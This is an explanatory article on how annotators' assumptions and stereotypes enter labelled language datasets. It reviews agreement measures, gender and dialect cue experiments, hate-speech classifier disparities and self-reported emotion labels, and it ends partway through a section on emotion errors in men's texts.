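# How annotators' assumptions and stereotypes enter labelled language datasets, and which remedies reduce them

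## What a label is and how an assumption becomes part of it

A labelled language dataset is a collection of texts in which a person has given each item a category or score, such as marking a film review as positive, a comment as offensive, or a sentence as referring to a woman. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the part of computer science that deals with human language, train and test models on these datasets. Social scientists use them to measure things like opinion or hostility in more text than anyone could read closely. The people who assign the labels, called annotators, may be crowdworkers from an online platform, trained assistants, or specialists such as physicians.

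A sentence about a surgeon may not indicate the surgeon's gender, and a short message may not reveal whether its writer was angry or joking. An annotator who has to choose a label anyway can rely on a stereotype, a belief about a social group that the annotator applies to an individual without evidence in the text. In the finished dataset, that label looks the same as one based on the text, and a model learns from both.

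### From a sentence to a gold label

In an invented example, a project wants to label the gender of the person in each sentence, and one sentence is "The nurse locked the clinic and drove home." A cue is a feature of the text that can trigger an assumption, such as a name, a pronoun, a job title or a dialect form. The only cue in this sentence is the job title. Whoever compiled the collection has already decided which cues the annotators will see.

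Assumptions can also enter through the guidelines, which are the written definitions, rules and examples that annotators follow. If the guidelines allow only "male" and "female", annotators can't record that the sentence gives no gender and have to guess. If they allow "not stated" but don't explain when to use it, some annotators will treat the word "nurse" as enough evidence that the person is a woman. A worked example in which the nurse happens to be a woman could lead all the annotators to make the same assumption.

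Three annotators read the sentence separately. Two picture a woman and write "female", and the third writes "not stated". Annotators in a hurry are more likely to write "female". James (2026) warns in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, that tight deadlines encourage superficial judgements and may raise agreement for the wrong reasons. Some tasks leave annotators little choice but to infer. If the three were labelling the mood of a diary entry's writer, for example, they would all be supplying third-party labels, which are a reader's labels for the writer's feelings or opinions.

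The project's organisers then measure inter-annotator agreement, which is how often annotators give the same label, usually corrected for chance. If agreement is low, they may rewrite the guidelines or drop an annotator. When most annotators write "female", the one who writes "not stated" looks careless.

Aggregation combines the separate answers into one, by majority vote, averaging or a statistical model. A majority vote labels this nurse female, because voting removes the mistakes that annotators make separately but keeps the ones they share. Adjudication, in which an expert or a discussion settles disagreements, could still correct the label, unless the adjudicator also pictures a woman. But an adjudicator who handles only disagreements never sees items on which everyone made the same assumption, and so would not have seen this sentence if all three annotators had written "female".

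The result is the gold label, the single label that the dataset treats as correct. Some projects instead keep a soft label, which is the distribution of the annotators' answers, such as two-thirds "female" and one-third "not stated". A soft label preserves the dissenting answers as well as those based on the stereotype.

### High agreement on wrong labels

Of all these steps, the agreement check is the one that readers most often take as proof of quality. Its standard tool for two annotators is Cohen's kappa:

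κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of items to which the two annotators gave the same label. Chance agreement is the share on which they would have matched if each had assigned labels at random, at their own usual rates. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

*Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) gives an example in which two annotators sort 100 utterances from a dialogue into statements and requests for information, and agree on 70. One annotator used "statement" for 30% of the items and the other for 40%, so chance agreement is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35, which is much less impressive than 70% agreement. The correction matters most when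 one label dominates. If 95% of items are statements, two people who assign labels at random in that proportion will agree on about 90% of them.

Two measures related to kappa are also common in this field. Fleiss' kappa can be used with more than two annotators. Krippendorff's alpha is calculated from disagreements, can be used when labels are missing, and can count a near miss on a rating scale as a smaller disagreement than a wide one. By convention, values above 0.8 indicate good reliability and values between 0.67 and 0.8 allow tentative conclusions. Artstein and Poesio trace this convention to content analysis. Krippendorff later called 0.8 a fairly low standard.

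Now take 100 invented sentences, each of which names an occupation and gives no gender. The right label is "not stated" every time. Two annotators ignore that option and go by the occupation:

| | Second annotator: male | Second annotator: female | Second annotator: not stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator: male | 45 | 5 | 0 |
| First annotator: female | 5 | 45 | 0 |
| First annotator: not stated | 0 | 0 | 0 |

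Two annotators each label 50 people male and 50 female, and they agree on 90 of the 100. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, so kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. This meets the conventional threshold for good reliability, even though every label in the dataset is wrong.

Kappa measures how consistently annotators apply a scheme (reliability), not whether the labels capture what they are supposed to capture (validity). Artstein and Poesio point out that two observers of the same event can share a prejudice and both be wrong, and James adds that biased guidelines can also produce high agreement. Kappa is a sound measure of reliability only if the annotators work independently, without discussing the labels beforehand. Artstein and Poesio also distrust agreement among long-standing colleagues of the researchers, who may agree because they know the project's aims and not because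 the written instructions are clear.

### Noise, bias and legitimate disagreement

Labelling errors can be random or systematic. Random errors, such as misreading a line or clicking the wrong button, push the labels in no particular direction over many items. Systematic errors depart from the intended concept in a consistent and predictable way. Both kinds can distort later analyses even when accuracy and agreement are high, according to *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026). Annotator bias is systematic error that comes from the annotator and not from the text, and stereotypes are one source of it.

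Systematic errors can distort a result more than random errors, even when there are fewer of them. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) simulated three artificial annotators counting adverse events in a drug trial. One made random errors, and the estimated effect of the drug on adverse events shrank towards zero, to about 0.62. The other two were more accurate overall, but each missed events in only one arm of the trial. Missing events in the treatment group lowered the estimate to 0.37 and made the drug look safer than it was, while missing events in the control group raised the estimate to 1.43. Similarly, an annotator who is right on most items but errs mainly on texts from one gender or dialect group will distort any comparison between groups.

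Artstein and Poesio describe simulations by Reidsma and Carletta in which machine-learning models learned well from very noisy labels if the annotators' disagreements had no pattern, but struggled with highly reproducible labels if the disagreements followed one. A model can learn annotators' stereotypes because they produce this kind of pattern.

Research on agreement also uses "annotator bias" in a narrower sense, for how much annotators differ in how often they use each label. This measure does not detect a leaning that all annotators share. In the example of the 100 sentences, it is zero because both annotators use "male" and "female" equally often.

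*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) sorts the sources of disagreement between annotators into the data (an ambiguous sentence), the task (an unclear question or a badly chosen scale) and the annotators themselves (their values, experience and lapses). Within each, it separates systematic variation from random variation. Some of the systematic variation is legitimate. For example, one person can find a joke offensive and another not, without either having misread it. The nurse sentence is different because nothing in its wording indicates a gender.

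Telling these cases apart in real data is hard. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried asking the annotators in *VariErr NLI*. The task was natural language inference, in which annotators decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. Four annotators labelled 500 items and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, they judged all the explanations, including their own, with the names removed. A label counted as an error if none of the annotators who gave it still accepted their own explanation.

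By that test, 188 of the 500 items (37.6%) contained an error. The researchers had drawn the items from a collection on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so the rate is probably higher than is typical for the task. Much variation remained, with an average of 1.5 different labels per item. In one item, the first sentence gave the price of a newspaper insert as perhaps "as low as 5 or 6 cents", and the second gave it as up to $5. One annotator marked this as a contradiction but rejected the argument for that label on rereading, evidently because the text gives a lowest price and no highest one. Two of the other three annotators still accepted the argument.

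The method is good at catching slips but less suited to catching convictions, because an annotator who believes that nurses are women will presumably still believe it a month later and approve the same explanation again.

Annotators are also less consistent than most projects assume. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) had 16 crowdworkers label 50 items in each of four tasks, then label them again two weeks later. On average, workers repeated their own answer 74.2% of the time, ranging from 69.2% for sentiment to 80.5% for anaphora (here, deciding whether an expression refers to something). Different workers agreed with each other on 66.7% of answers. The researchers chose items with a history of disagreement, so the share of answers that changed, about a quarter, is not a fair estimate of inconsistency in general. Still, a good part of the apparent disagreement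 between annotators may come from individuals answering inconsistently. Among more than 80,000 papers in the field's main archive, Abercrombie and colleagues found only 56 that reported how consistent individual annotators were with themselves.

They hoped the two measures together would show why annotators disagree. Stable annotators who differed from one another would indicate subjective judgement, and unstable ones an ambiguous or difficult item. A test did not support this. Two trained researchers sorted the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward, but they often disagreed with each other, and their categories had no significant relation to the agreement figures. The scheme also fails to flag a stereotype that all the annotators hold firmly, because such a stereotype produces high agreement on both measures, and the scheme classes items with high agreement as straightforward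 and of good quality.

Statistical models have the same limit. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) reports a case study in which annotators judged the validity of each other's labels and approved about 90% of them. The remaining disagreement came largely from stable differences in strictness and lasting alignments between particular annotators, not from ambiguous items alone. This is good evidence against treating disagreement as noise, but it doesn't show whether the strict or the lenient annotators were right.

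### Three yardsticks

To show that an assumption has entered the labels, researchers need something to compare the labels with. They have used three kinds of comparison.

In a cue-change experiment, annotators see the same text in different versions, for example with a woman's name in one and a man's in the other. This is the strongest design for establishing cause, because if the versions are assigned at random, a difference in the average label must come from the cue. However, the experiment misses assumptions that do not depend on that cue. With the 100 occupation sentences, adding or removing a dialect spelling might not change the labels, even if annotators were still choosing wrong labels because of the job titles. A difference also does not show which version got the better label, or whether the label should have changed at all. Changing "he" to "she" should change a label for gender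 but not one for competence.

Comparison with a known truth checks labels against an answer from outside the text, such as the writer's own report of what they felt. James recommends such external references as evidence of validity. But the comparison counts errors of every kind, and annotators will make many errors without any stereotype when a text holds too little information. Researchers therefore have to check whether the mistakes lean in the direction a stereotype would predict. An annotator who relies on a stereotype can also score well. If 90 of 100 nurses in a collection are women, an annotator who always writes "female" will be right 90 times, even if the sentences give no evidence of gender.

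The truth must also come from a source that does not share the assumption. When a test compares a language model with human annotators, a model that repeats the annotators' errors appears accurate because it agrees with them. *AltRA-Test* (2026) attributes this limitation to every test that uses human labels as its reference.

Group comparison looks for a group disparity, which is a difference in labels between groups of annotators who saw the same items and instructions. Xu and Jurgens cite studies in which political and racial attitudes were associated with judgements of toxicity, including judgements of African American English. For word similarity, sentiment and inference, demographic traits did not consistently explain the labels, and Xu and Jurgens caution that a group's average does not predict how any one member will label. A disparity also does not show which group is more accurate,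 and it may reflect knowledge more than prejudice. In one study they cite, community insiders labelled gang-related language differently from academics. Group comparison cannot detect a stereotype common to all the groups, because it creates no disparity.

A remedy can therefore succeed on one measure and fail on another. Suppose the two annotators of the 100 sentences receive a new rule to use the usual gender of each occupation, as listed in a table. They now agree perfectly and any disparity between them disappears, but all the labels are still wrong. If instead only one of them learns to write "not stated", half of the labels become right, but kappa drops from 0.8 to 0.

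### What papers report about their annotators

Outsiders can judge these risks only if a paper describes how its labels were produced. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reviews 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025 in the main conferences and journal of the Association for Computational Linguistics. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, extracted the details. On 72 tasks that human readers had also coded, it matched the answers they settled on 79.9% of the time, about as often as the readers had agreed with each other.

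Most tasks came with practical details: 90.4% with the source of the annotators and 86.0% with the number of items. Only 34.1% came with guidelines that would let someone repeat the work, and 18.7% with any mention of annotator training. Reporting has improved, from a low base:

| Share of tasks that report | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reusable guidelines | 20.1% | 39.8% |
| Annotator training | 12.9% | 21.0% |
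| A named agreement measure | 34.5% | 42.0% |
| Annotators' gender | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Annotators' age | 0.8% | 7.3% |
| Annotators' political orientation | 0.1% | 0.7% |

Over the whole period, about 60% of tasks name no agreement measure. This overstates the neglect somewhat, because the total includes tasks with a single annotator, whose labels cannot be compared with anyone else's. The figure for guidelines is also uncertain, since the human readers agreed with each other on that question only 66% of the time. However, Kunilovskaya and colleagues found their papers by searching for words such as "annotator" in titles and abstracts, which may favour work by researchers who take annotation seriously and so understate the neglect. Annotators may also have been trained even when no training is reported.

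About three-quarters of the tasks have no reported method for settling disagreements, and 14 of the 2,667 kept soft labels. The association introduced a checklist for responsible research in 2022, and reporting continued to improve afterwards, but more slowly than before. Papers on subjects like hate speech, stance and sentiment, where an annotator's background is most likely to matter, were no better documented overall than the rest.

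## Experiments that hide or reveal gender, occupation and dialect cues

Researchers can test whether annotators use a cue by removing it (replacing "she" with "they"), swapping it (replacing "she" with "he"), or leaving the text unchanged and explaining the cue, for instance by telling annotators which dialect a message is probably in. If the labels change, annotators were using the cue. This is not always an error, because some tasks require annotators to use certain cues as evidence.

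Much of this work uses coreference resolution, the task of deciding which expressions in a text refer to the same person. English pronouns show gender but most job titles do not, so a reader who links "she" to the nurse rather than the surgeon may be relying on the wording of the sentence or on an expectation about who does which job.

### Hiding the gender of pronouns and names

Cao and Daumé (2019), in *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution*, took passages from Wikipedia that contain a pronoun and two names, and asked crowdworkers which of the two people the pronoun refers to. Workers also marked whether they were definitely sure, probably sure or unsure. The researchers edited the passages in four ways:

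- They replaced "he" and "she" with "they" or with a newer gender-neutral pronoun such as "xey" or "ze".
- They replaced each name with an initial and a random surname.
- They replaced gendered nouns with neutral ones, such as "sister" with "sibling".
- They deleted forms of address such as "Mrs."

In one passage, Mrs. Rebekah Johnson Bobbitt is the younger sister of Lyndon B. Johnson, the 36th US president, and "she" worked at the Library of Congress before "her brother" entered politics. Together, the four edits remove "Mrs.", replace the two names with M. Booth and T. Schneider, and change "sister" and "brother" to "sibling", "she" to "they" and "her" to "their".

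In one series of edits, Cao and Daumé started from the original text and hid a single kind of cue. In the other, they started with all the cues hidden, restored the pronouns, and then restored one other kind of cue at a time.

Neutral pronouns lowered accuracy significantly. Names also affected accuracy when Cao and Daumé compared the edited passages with the originals, but restoring names after gendered pronouns had been restored made no significant difference. Gendered nouns, which occurred in 49% of the passages, had no significant effect. Neither did forms of address, but they occurred in only 3% of the passages, so the experiment had little chance of detecting an effect. The workers' certainty rose and fell with their accuracy, so they had a reasonable sense of when they were guessing.

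Cao and Daumé conclude from these results that annotators rely most on gender-based inferences, and on social stereotypes in particular, to resolve pronouns. They base this on the passages in which only the pronoun still shows gender. In those passages, "she" can help a reader choose between M. Booth and T. Schneider only if the reader has a social reason to expect one of them to be a woman or a man. But that reason may be a fact rather than a stereotype. For example, a reader may decide that "she" is not the president because every US president so far has been a man. In the original passage the reader doesn't need a social reason, because "she" matches "sister" in meaning.

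The direction of the effect also counts against Cao and Daumé's interpretation. Accuracy fell when pronouns no longer showed gender, which means annotators' inferences from it were mostly correct. If stereotypes had been misleading annotators, hiding gender should have raised accuracy on passages that go against the stereotype, but Cao and Daumé do not report results for those passages separately.

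Some of the drop may come from the replacements themselves. "They" can refer to both siblings, and many readers have never seen "xey". A writer who could not use "she" to identify the sister would probably have repeated her name, so the edited passages are harder than text that people write without gendered pronouns.

The experiment is good evidence that annotators use gender to resolve pronouns, but weak evidence that they misuse it. Cao and Daumé make a stronger case for a narrower claim. In their example "John and Mary visited her mother", most annotators will link "her" to Mary, which is usually right but wrong whenever John goes by "she". High average accuracy hides these errors, which mainly affect transgender people.

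### Swapping the pronoun when the sentence settles the answer

A cleaner test of stereotyping uses sentences in which the pronoun's gender should not affect whom it refers to. Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) wrote 720 such sentences, called Winogender schemas, for *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*. In one pair, a paramedic performs CPR on a passenger "even though she knew it was too late" or "even though she was already dead". The pronoun must refer to the paramedic in the first version and the passenger in the second, whether it is "she", "he" or "they". The set covers 60 occupations, with two sentence templates for each. Each template comes with three pronouns and two ways of naming the other person ("the passenger" or "someone").

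The researchers built the set to test software, but they first checked it on people, with ten crowdworkers answering each sentence. Of the 7,200 answers, 94.9% were as intended, and the majority answer was right for 718 of the 720 sentences. Both exceptions used "they". The software did much worse. A rule-based program gave different answers to the "he" and "she" versions of 68% of the sentences, while a statistical program did so for 28% and a neural network for 13%.

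Rudinger and colleagues found stereotyped errors in the output of coreference programs. They suggest that the programs overgeneralise from gender and so make mistakes that people do not make on the same sentences. Cao and Daumé misread the study when they write that it found stereotypes in human-annotated data and that their own results confirm this.

The annotators' wrong answers, about 370 in all, may still have leaned towards the stereotype. The researchers checked this for the software, which did worse when the right answer went against an occupation's usual gender, but they give no such breakdown for people. They also wrote the sentences to be as unambiguous as possible, and ordinary text is less clear.

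A well-known riddle shows how much that matters. A boy's father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon who sees the boy says, "I can't operate on this boy, he's my son!" Most people reportedly fail to work out that the surgeon is the boy's mother. The riddle has no "she" to indicate a woman, and listeners have to think of the mother themselves, whereas the crowdworkers only had to choose between two people named in the sentence.

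### Reading under time pressure

Lior and Stanovsky (2023), in *Comparing Humans and Models on a Similar Scale*, ran two experiments with 33 crowdworkers to test whether haste makes people rely more on stereotypes. In the first, they measured each worker's normal reading pace and then showed sentences for a randomly chosen 75%, 50% or 25% of the time the worker would usually need. After each sentence disappeared, the worker answered a question. For example, after a sentence in which a developer talks to a cashier and invites "him" for coffee, the question was "What is the gender of the cashier?" The options were male, female, neutral and unknown. Half of all questions were about other things, to keep workers from concentrating on pronouns.

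Some sentences came from Winogender and a similar constructed set, WinoBias. Others came from natural sources such as Wikipedia and medical papers. Lior and Stanovsky compared accuracy on sentences that fit a stereotype (a nurse who is "she") with accuracy on sentences that go against one (a nurse who is "he"), and ran two language-processing models on the same sentences:

| | Constructed, fits stereotype | Constructed, against stereotype | Natural, fits stereotype | Natural, against stereotype |
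|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, 75% of reading time | 89.8% | 89.7% | 87.8% | 82.8% |
| People, 50% of reading time | 88.8% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| People, 25% of reading time | 78.7% | 78.5% | 82.6% | 75.7% |
| SpanBERT (model) | 86.5% | 73.4% | 62.2% | 60.0% |
| s2e (model) | 91.3% | 77.7% | 61.7% | 59.3% |

On constructed sentences, people showed almost no gap, even when they had so little time that their accuracy dropped by 11 points. On natural sentences, the gap was 5.0 points with the most time and 6.9 with the least. Lior and Stanovsky conclude that people become more biased when they have less time, but the evidence for this is weak. The increase is under two points, appears only on the natural sentences, and is reported without a significance test.

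The gap is also hard to interpret. The natural sentences about male nurses differ from those about female nurses in more than the pronoun, so one set may be longer or more difficult. People's mistakes were spread across occupations, including those without a strong association with one gender, while the models' mistakes were concentrated on the strongly gendered ones. If occupational stereotypes caused most of the human errors, one would expect those errors to be concentrated there too.

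However, the scoring may have hidden some stereotyping. If the sentence said "him" and the worker answered "female", the researchers discarded the answer as a misreading unrelated to coreference. But a worker relying on a stereotype would also answer "female" about a male nurse. On the constructed sentences, these discarded answers rose from about 2% to 5% at the shortest reading time.

The second experiment timed how long workers took to choose a pronoun as they built each sentence word by word, picking each next word from two options. Workers took longer to choose pronouns that went against the stereotype, but only in roughly the slowest fifth of responses for constructed sentences and the slowest half for natural ones. They still chose correctly 98% of the time. An expectation can therefore slow a reader down without changing the label, if the text contains the answer and the reader has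 time to find it.

### Guessing a pronoun from an occupation

People have much more room for stereotypes when the text does not contain the answer. In *Exploring Gender Bias Beyond Occupational Titles*, Sabir and Sharma (2025) used sentences such as "The chef mentioned that the recipe was crafted by" followed by a blank for a pronoun, with nothing to indicate the chef's gender. Without instructions, participants favoured male pronouns in 80.74% of cases on average across all occupations. The researchers then told them to look up unfamiliar occupations such as astronomer online, for example in labour statistics. After this, the male share fell by 20% for two participants.

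This very small study compared one professional annotator with three other people. Sabir and Sharma add that more participants produced the same drop, but they do not say how many, and they report no significance test. They also leave unclear whether the 20% drop is in percentage points or relative. Starting from the average, the male share would fall to about 61% if it is in percentage points and about 65% if it is relative. They describe the two participants as close to GPT-4 Turbo, a language model that chose male pronouns 59% of the time, which fits the 61% figure better. The study apparently had no comparison group that answered twice without looking anything up, so the drop may partly reflect people noticing what the study was about.

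Sabir and Sharma think that people default to "he" when they don't know an occupation. If so, the problem is partly ignorance, and information could reduce it. But a person who looks up an occupation and picks the more common gender is still guessing, and their labels may be more lopsided than the statistics. In the figures Rudinger and colleagues used, 38.5% of managers in the United States were female. An annotator who always picked the more common gender would label every manager male, as all three of their programs did. At best, consulting statistics brings the overall share of male labels closer to reality.

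### Telling annotators about dialect

When annotators judge offensive language, the information they lack is often what a word means to the people who use it. Many African Americans, and some other people, use a dialect called African American English (AAE). In AAE, "I saw his ass yesterday" just means "I saw him yesterday". *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that Perspective, a toxicity detector from Google's parent company, gave the first sentence a toxicity score of 95% and the second 6%.

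To see whether annotators make the same mistake, Sap and colleagues collected five annotations for each of 1,351 tweets under each of three conditions. A control group of 110 crowdworkers saw only the tweet. A second group of 143 also saw its likely dialect, as estimated by a program from the words in the tweet. A third group of 81 saw the likely race of its author, inferred from the dialect. All of them judged whether the tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone. For the AAE tweets, the answers were:

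| | Tweet only | With likely dialect | With author's likely race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive to anyone: yes | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Offensive to anyone: maybe | 25.1% | 22.7% | 28.4% |
| Offensive to anyone: no | 32.3% | 44.1% | 41.4% |
| Offensive to you: yes | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information significantly lowered the ratings of offensiveness to anyone, but only the information about race significantly affected the ratings of offensiveness to the workers themselves.

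The instructions in both conditions also stated that certain words are usually less toxic when a minority speaker uses them, and gave examples from AAE. The race condition included worked examples too, among them harmless tweets by Black authors marked as not toxic. The workers therefore learned both who had probably written a tweet and how they should judge it. An experiment would need one group that sees only the dialect or race and another that sees only the explanation of the words to separate the two effects. Sap and colleagues also raise the possibility that workers were trying not to seem prejudiced.

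The design has other gaps. The researchers used different workers in each condition but do not describe assigning them at random, although the share of White workers was similar throughout (72% to 77%). They give results only for the AAE tweets, so it isn't clear whether the instructions made workers more lenient in general. They report agreement between workers only for the experiment as a whole, so readers can't tell whether the extra information made workers agree more. Workers' racial attitudes, which other studies associate with toxicity ratings, may also have influenced the answers.

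The experiment also had no independent standard for which tweets were offensive. The argument that the lower ratings were more accurate rests on linguistic research into how AAE speakers use these words. That argument is strong for a sentence like "I saw his ass yesterday", but some of the 1,351 tweets were presumably real insults, and the results don't show whether workers also became more willing to excuse those.

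### Classifiers trained on the labels

Sap and colleagues also examined two widely used datasets that crowdworkers had labelled without any information about dialect. In one, tweets with more features of AAE were more likely to be labelled offensive (a correlation of 0.42). The researchers trained a classifier on this dataset and tested it on unseen tweets. Among tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, it flagged 46.3% of those in AAE and 9.0% of those in white-aligned English (wording typical of areas with mostly white residents). A classifier trained on the other dataset wrongly flagged 26.0% of AAE tweets and 4.5% of white-aligned tweets as abusive.

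Overall accuracy did not reveal the problem, because the first classifier was right on 94.3% of AAE tweets and only 87.5% of white-aligned ones. This was presumably because annotators had labelled so many AAE tweets offensive that predicting "offensive" was usually correct. These error rates also leave out any harmless AAE tweets that both the annotators and the classifier called offensive.

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, ran a similar comparison on five datasets, including those two. They trained a simple classifier on each and applied it to tweets by users whose language was predominantly black-aligned (1.1 million tweets) or white-aligned (14.5 million). The datasets had different kinds of annotators:

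| Who labelled the training data | Label predicted | Black-aligned tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers (2016) | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| Feminist and anti-racist activists (2016) | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| Crowdworkers (2017) | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| Researchers (2017) | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| Crowdworkers (2018) | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% |

All five classifiers flagged black-aligned tweets more often, including the one trained on labels from activists, whom one might expect to be more careful. But these results are weaker evidence about annotators than Sap and colleagues' experiment. The datasets' makers collected tweets by searching for keywords, and at least one search returned a disproportionate number of AAE tweets containing words that annotators marked as offensive. A classifier could learn to associate the dialect with abuse from such a collection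 even if every label were correct.

The two groups of users may also differ in how often they use the words that influence the classifiers' predictions. Davidson and colleagues tested whether this explained the gaps by comparing only tweets that contained the same word. Among tweets containing a variant of a racial slur that many African Americans use innocuously, most of the gaps shrank and some reversed. For example, the classifier trained on the 2017 crowdworker labels classified 57.8% of the black-aligned tweets as hate speech, compared with 64.5% of the white-aligned ones. Among tweets containing a common sexist insult, the classifier trained on the 2018 labels still predicted hate speech 2.7 times as often for black-aligned tweets as for white-aligned ones. Differences in word frequency therefore explain part of the disparity, but probably not all of it.

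The program that estimated dialect also worked from the words in the tweets, and some of those words may be the same ones that the classifiers treat as offensive. Sap and colleagues partly avoided this problem by using a collection of tweets whose authors had reported their own race. The disparity was smaller there but remained. The first classifier was 1.5 times as likely to label tweets by African American authors "offensive", compared with more than twice as likely when the researchers grouped tweets by dialect.

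Sap and colleagues' results suggest that explaining the dialect would produce fairer training data, but they did not train a classifier on the labels from their experiment to test whether it would be fairer too.

### When to mask cues and when to add context

These experiments suggest two remedies. A project can mask cues so that annotators cannot react to them, or add context so that annotators interpret the text better.

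Masking suits tasks in which the cue is irrelevant to the label. Annotators rating how competent a job applicant sounds, for example, don't need the applicant's name or pronouns. Masking can also make a dataset usefully harder. *The Knowref Coreference Corpus* (2018) removes gender and number cues from a pronoun task so that models must infer the answer from the events in the sentence, such as the link between being overwhelmed and hiring someone. This works when the rest of the sentence determines the answer, as it does in the Winogender schemas. In many of Cao and Daumé's passages it did not, and hiding the pronoun's gender removed evidence that annotators needed. Masking pronouns in those passages would reduce gender-based inferences but produce more wrong labels.

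Masking also never removes every cue. Cao and Daumé could list gendered nouns and forms of address, but not everything that might suggest a woman or a man to a reader, such as an occupation, a hobby or a turn of phrase. Annotators who have to give an answer may replace one assumption with another. Sabir and Sharma's participants seem to have fallen back on "he" when an occupation meant little to them, and in emotion labelling some errors persist when the writer's gender is hidden. When a sentence does not state someone's gender, letting annotators record this is more useful than masking, which gives them even less information.

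Context helps when the meaning of a text depends on something annotators may not know, such as how AAE speakers use a word, but it can also introduce a new cue for stereotypes. An estimate of an author's race may be wrong, and even a correct one encourages annotators to judge the author rather than the tweet. When workers rated whether a tweet could offend anyone, telling them the author's likely race lowered the average rating no more than telling them the dialect did. For that question, explaining the words without mentioning the author might therefore work as well, but Sap and colleagues did not test this, and their dialect instructions also linked dialect to race.

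Context can also lead annotators to overlook evidence in the text. An annotator who has learned that a word is harmless in AAE may stop checking whether a particular tweet uses it to insult someone. Similarly, an annotator who has looked up the share of women among nurses may stop checking whether the sentence contains any information about this particular nurse. A project that adds context should therefore include some clear insults in the dialect and measure how many of them annotators miss.

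The last difficulty affects models trained on the labels. If annotators judge a word harmless from a Black author and offensive from a white one, the same text can carry two labels, and a classifier that receives only the text cannot learn when each applies. Davidson and colleagues ask what a platform should do when a white user directs such a word at a Black user. To handle that case, a system would also need information about the two people and their relationship, and many users would have good reason to object to its collection.

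## Sentiment and emotion labels checked against the writer's own report

Emotion labels can be checked against the writer's own report, an independent standard that Sap and colleagues lacked. If a man tags his post "lonely" and an annotator labels it "happy", the annotator has probably misread it.

The writer's report is an imperfect standard because people pick tags carelessly, misremember, or feel things they don't express in the text. It is also the right standard only if the labels are meant to record what writers felt rather than how their texts come across, and instructions for sentiment labelling should specify which. Most collections have no such reports. Clinicians, for instance, don't tag their medical notes with their feelings about the patient.

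### How often readers recover the writer's emotion

One way to get a writer's report is to choose the emotion first. Troiano, Padó and Klinger (2019), in *Crowdsourcing and Validating Event-focused Emotion Corpora for German and English*, asked crowdworkers in the United Kingdom and Ireland to complete sentences such as "I felt joy when..." with an event from their own lives. This produced 143 descriptions for each of seven emotions, or 1,001 in all, a collection called enISEAR. The researchers then removed the emotion word and asked five new annotators per text which of the seven emotions the writer had most likely felt. Their counts give these results:

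| Writer's emotion | Labels that match it | Texts (of 143) on which all five annotators match |
|---|---|---|
| Joy | 99.2% | 137 |
| Sadness | 86.3% | 97 |
| Fear | 82.9% | 86 |
| Anger | 73.6% | 59 |
| Guilt | 73.3% | 44 |
| Disgust | 60.4% | 53 |
| Shame | 47.0% | 23 |

Annotators recognised joy easily, partly because it was the only pleasant emotion on the list. They often mistook shame for guilt and disgust for anger. Such errors can occur without stereotyping. One writer, for example, felt shame "when my daughter was rude to my wife", an event that could just as well have caused anger or sadness.

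Agreement is also low between outside annotators and people labelling their own messages. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), which covers customer-service conversations, Krippendorff's alpha between participants' reports and outside annotators' labels averaged only 0.21.

*Uncovering the Limits of Text-based Emotion Detection* (2021) uses posts from Vent, a social network, with emotion labels from the writers. A model predicted those labels about 20% better than human readers did, in relative terms, as measured by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when more of the right labels are found and fewer wrong ones are added. The model scored 0.181 against the writers' labels but 0.246, about a third higher, against the readers' labels, perhaps in part because readers favour certain emotions.

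### Higher error rates on men's texts

Readers may also misjudge some groups of writers more than others. Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men*, tested for such a difference between men and women. Earlier research suggested that the difference could go either way. Software often does worse on women's data, but women tend to express emotion more openly, and men report more difficulty describing their feelings. The researchers pre-registered the study, recording their hypotheses, methods and significance thresholds in advance.

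The posts came from TalkLife, a platform where users share emotional experiences and tag each post with a mood. The final set held 1,711,514 posts by 146,883 users who had given their gender as male or female and had used one of 16 tags, such as "lonely", "furious" or "excited". Nine classifiers, three of them based on dictionaries of emotional words, labelled the posts. The main measure was how often a classifier labelled a negative post positive or the reverse.

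Error rates were significantly higher for men in all 18 combinations of classifier and sentiment. They were also higher in 43 of 45 combinations of classifier and broader emotion, and in 115 of 144 of classifier and mood tag. No combination showed a significantly higher rate for women. The researchers also tested nine language models outside the registered plan, and these too did worse on men's posts.

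The TalkLife results concern software, since no human annotators labelled the posts. Smirnov and colleagues suspected that the classifiers had learned these errors from human labels, so they used enISEAR to check whether people make the same ones. enISEAR records each writer's gender, which the annotators did not know.

| | Errors on men's texts | Errors on women's texts | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
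| All 5,005 labels, counted separately | 27.8% | 23.6% | 0.001 |
| One majority label for each of 1,001 texts | 23.4% | 18.2% | 0.047 |

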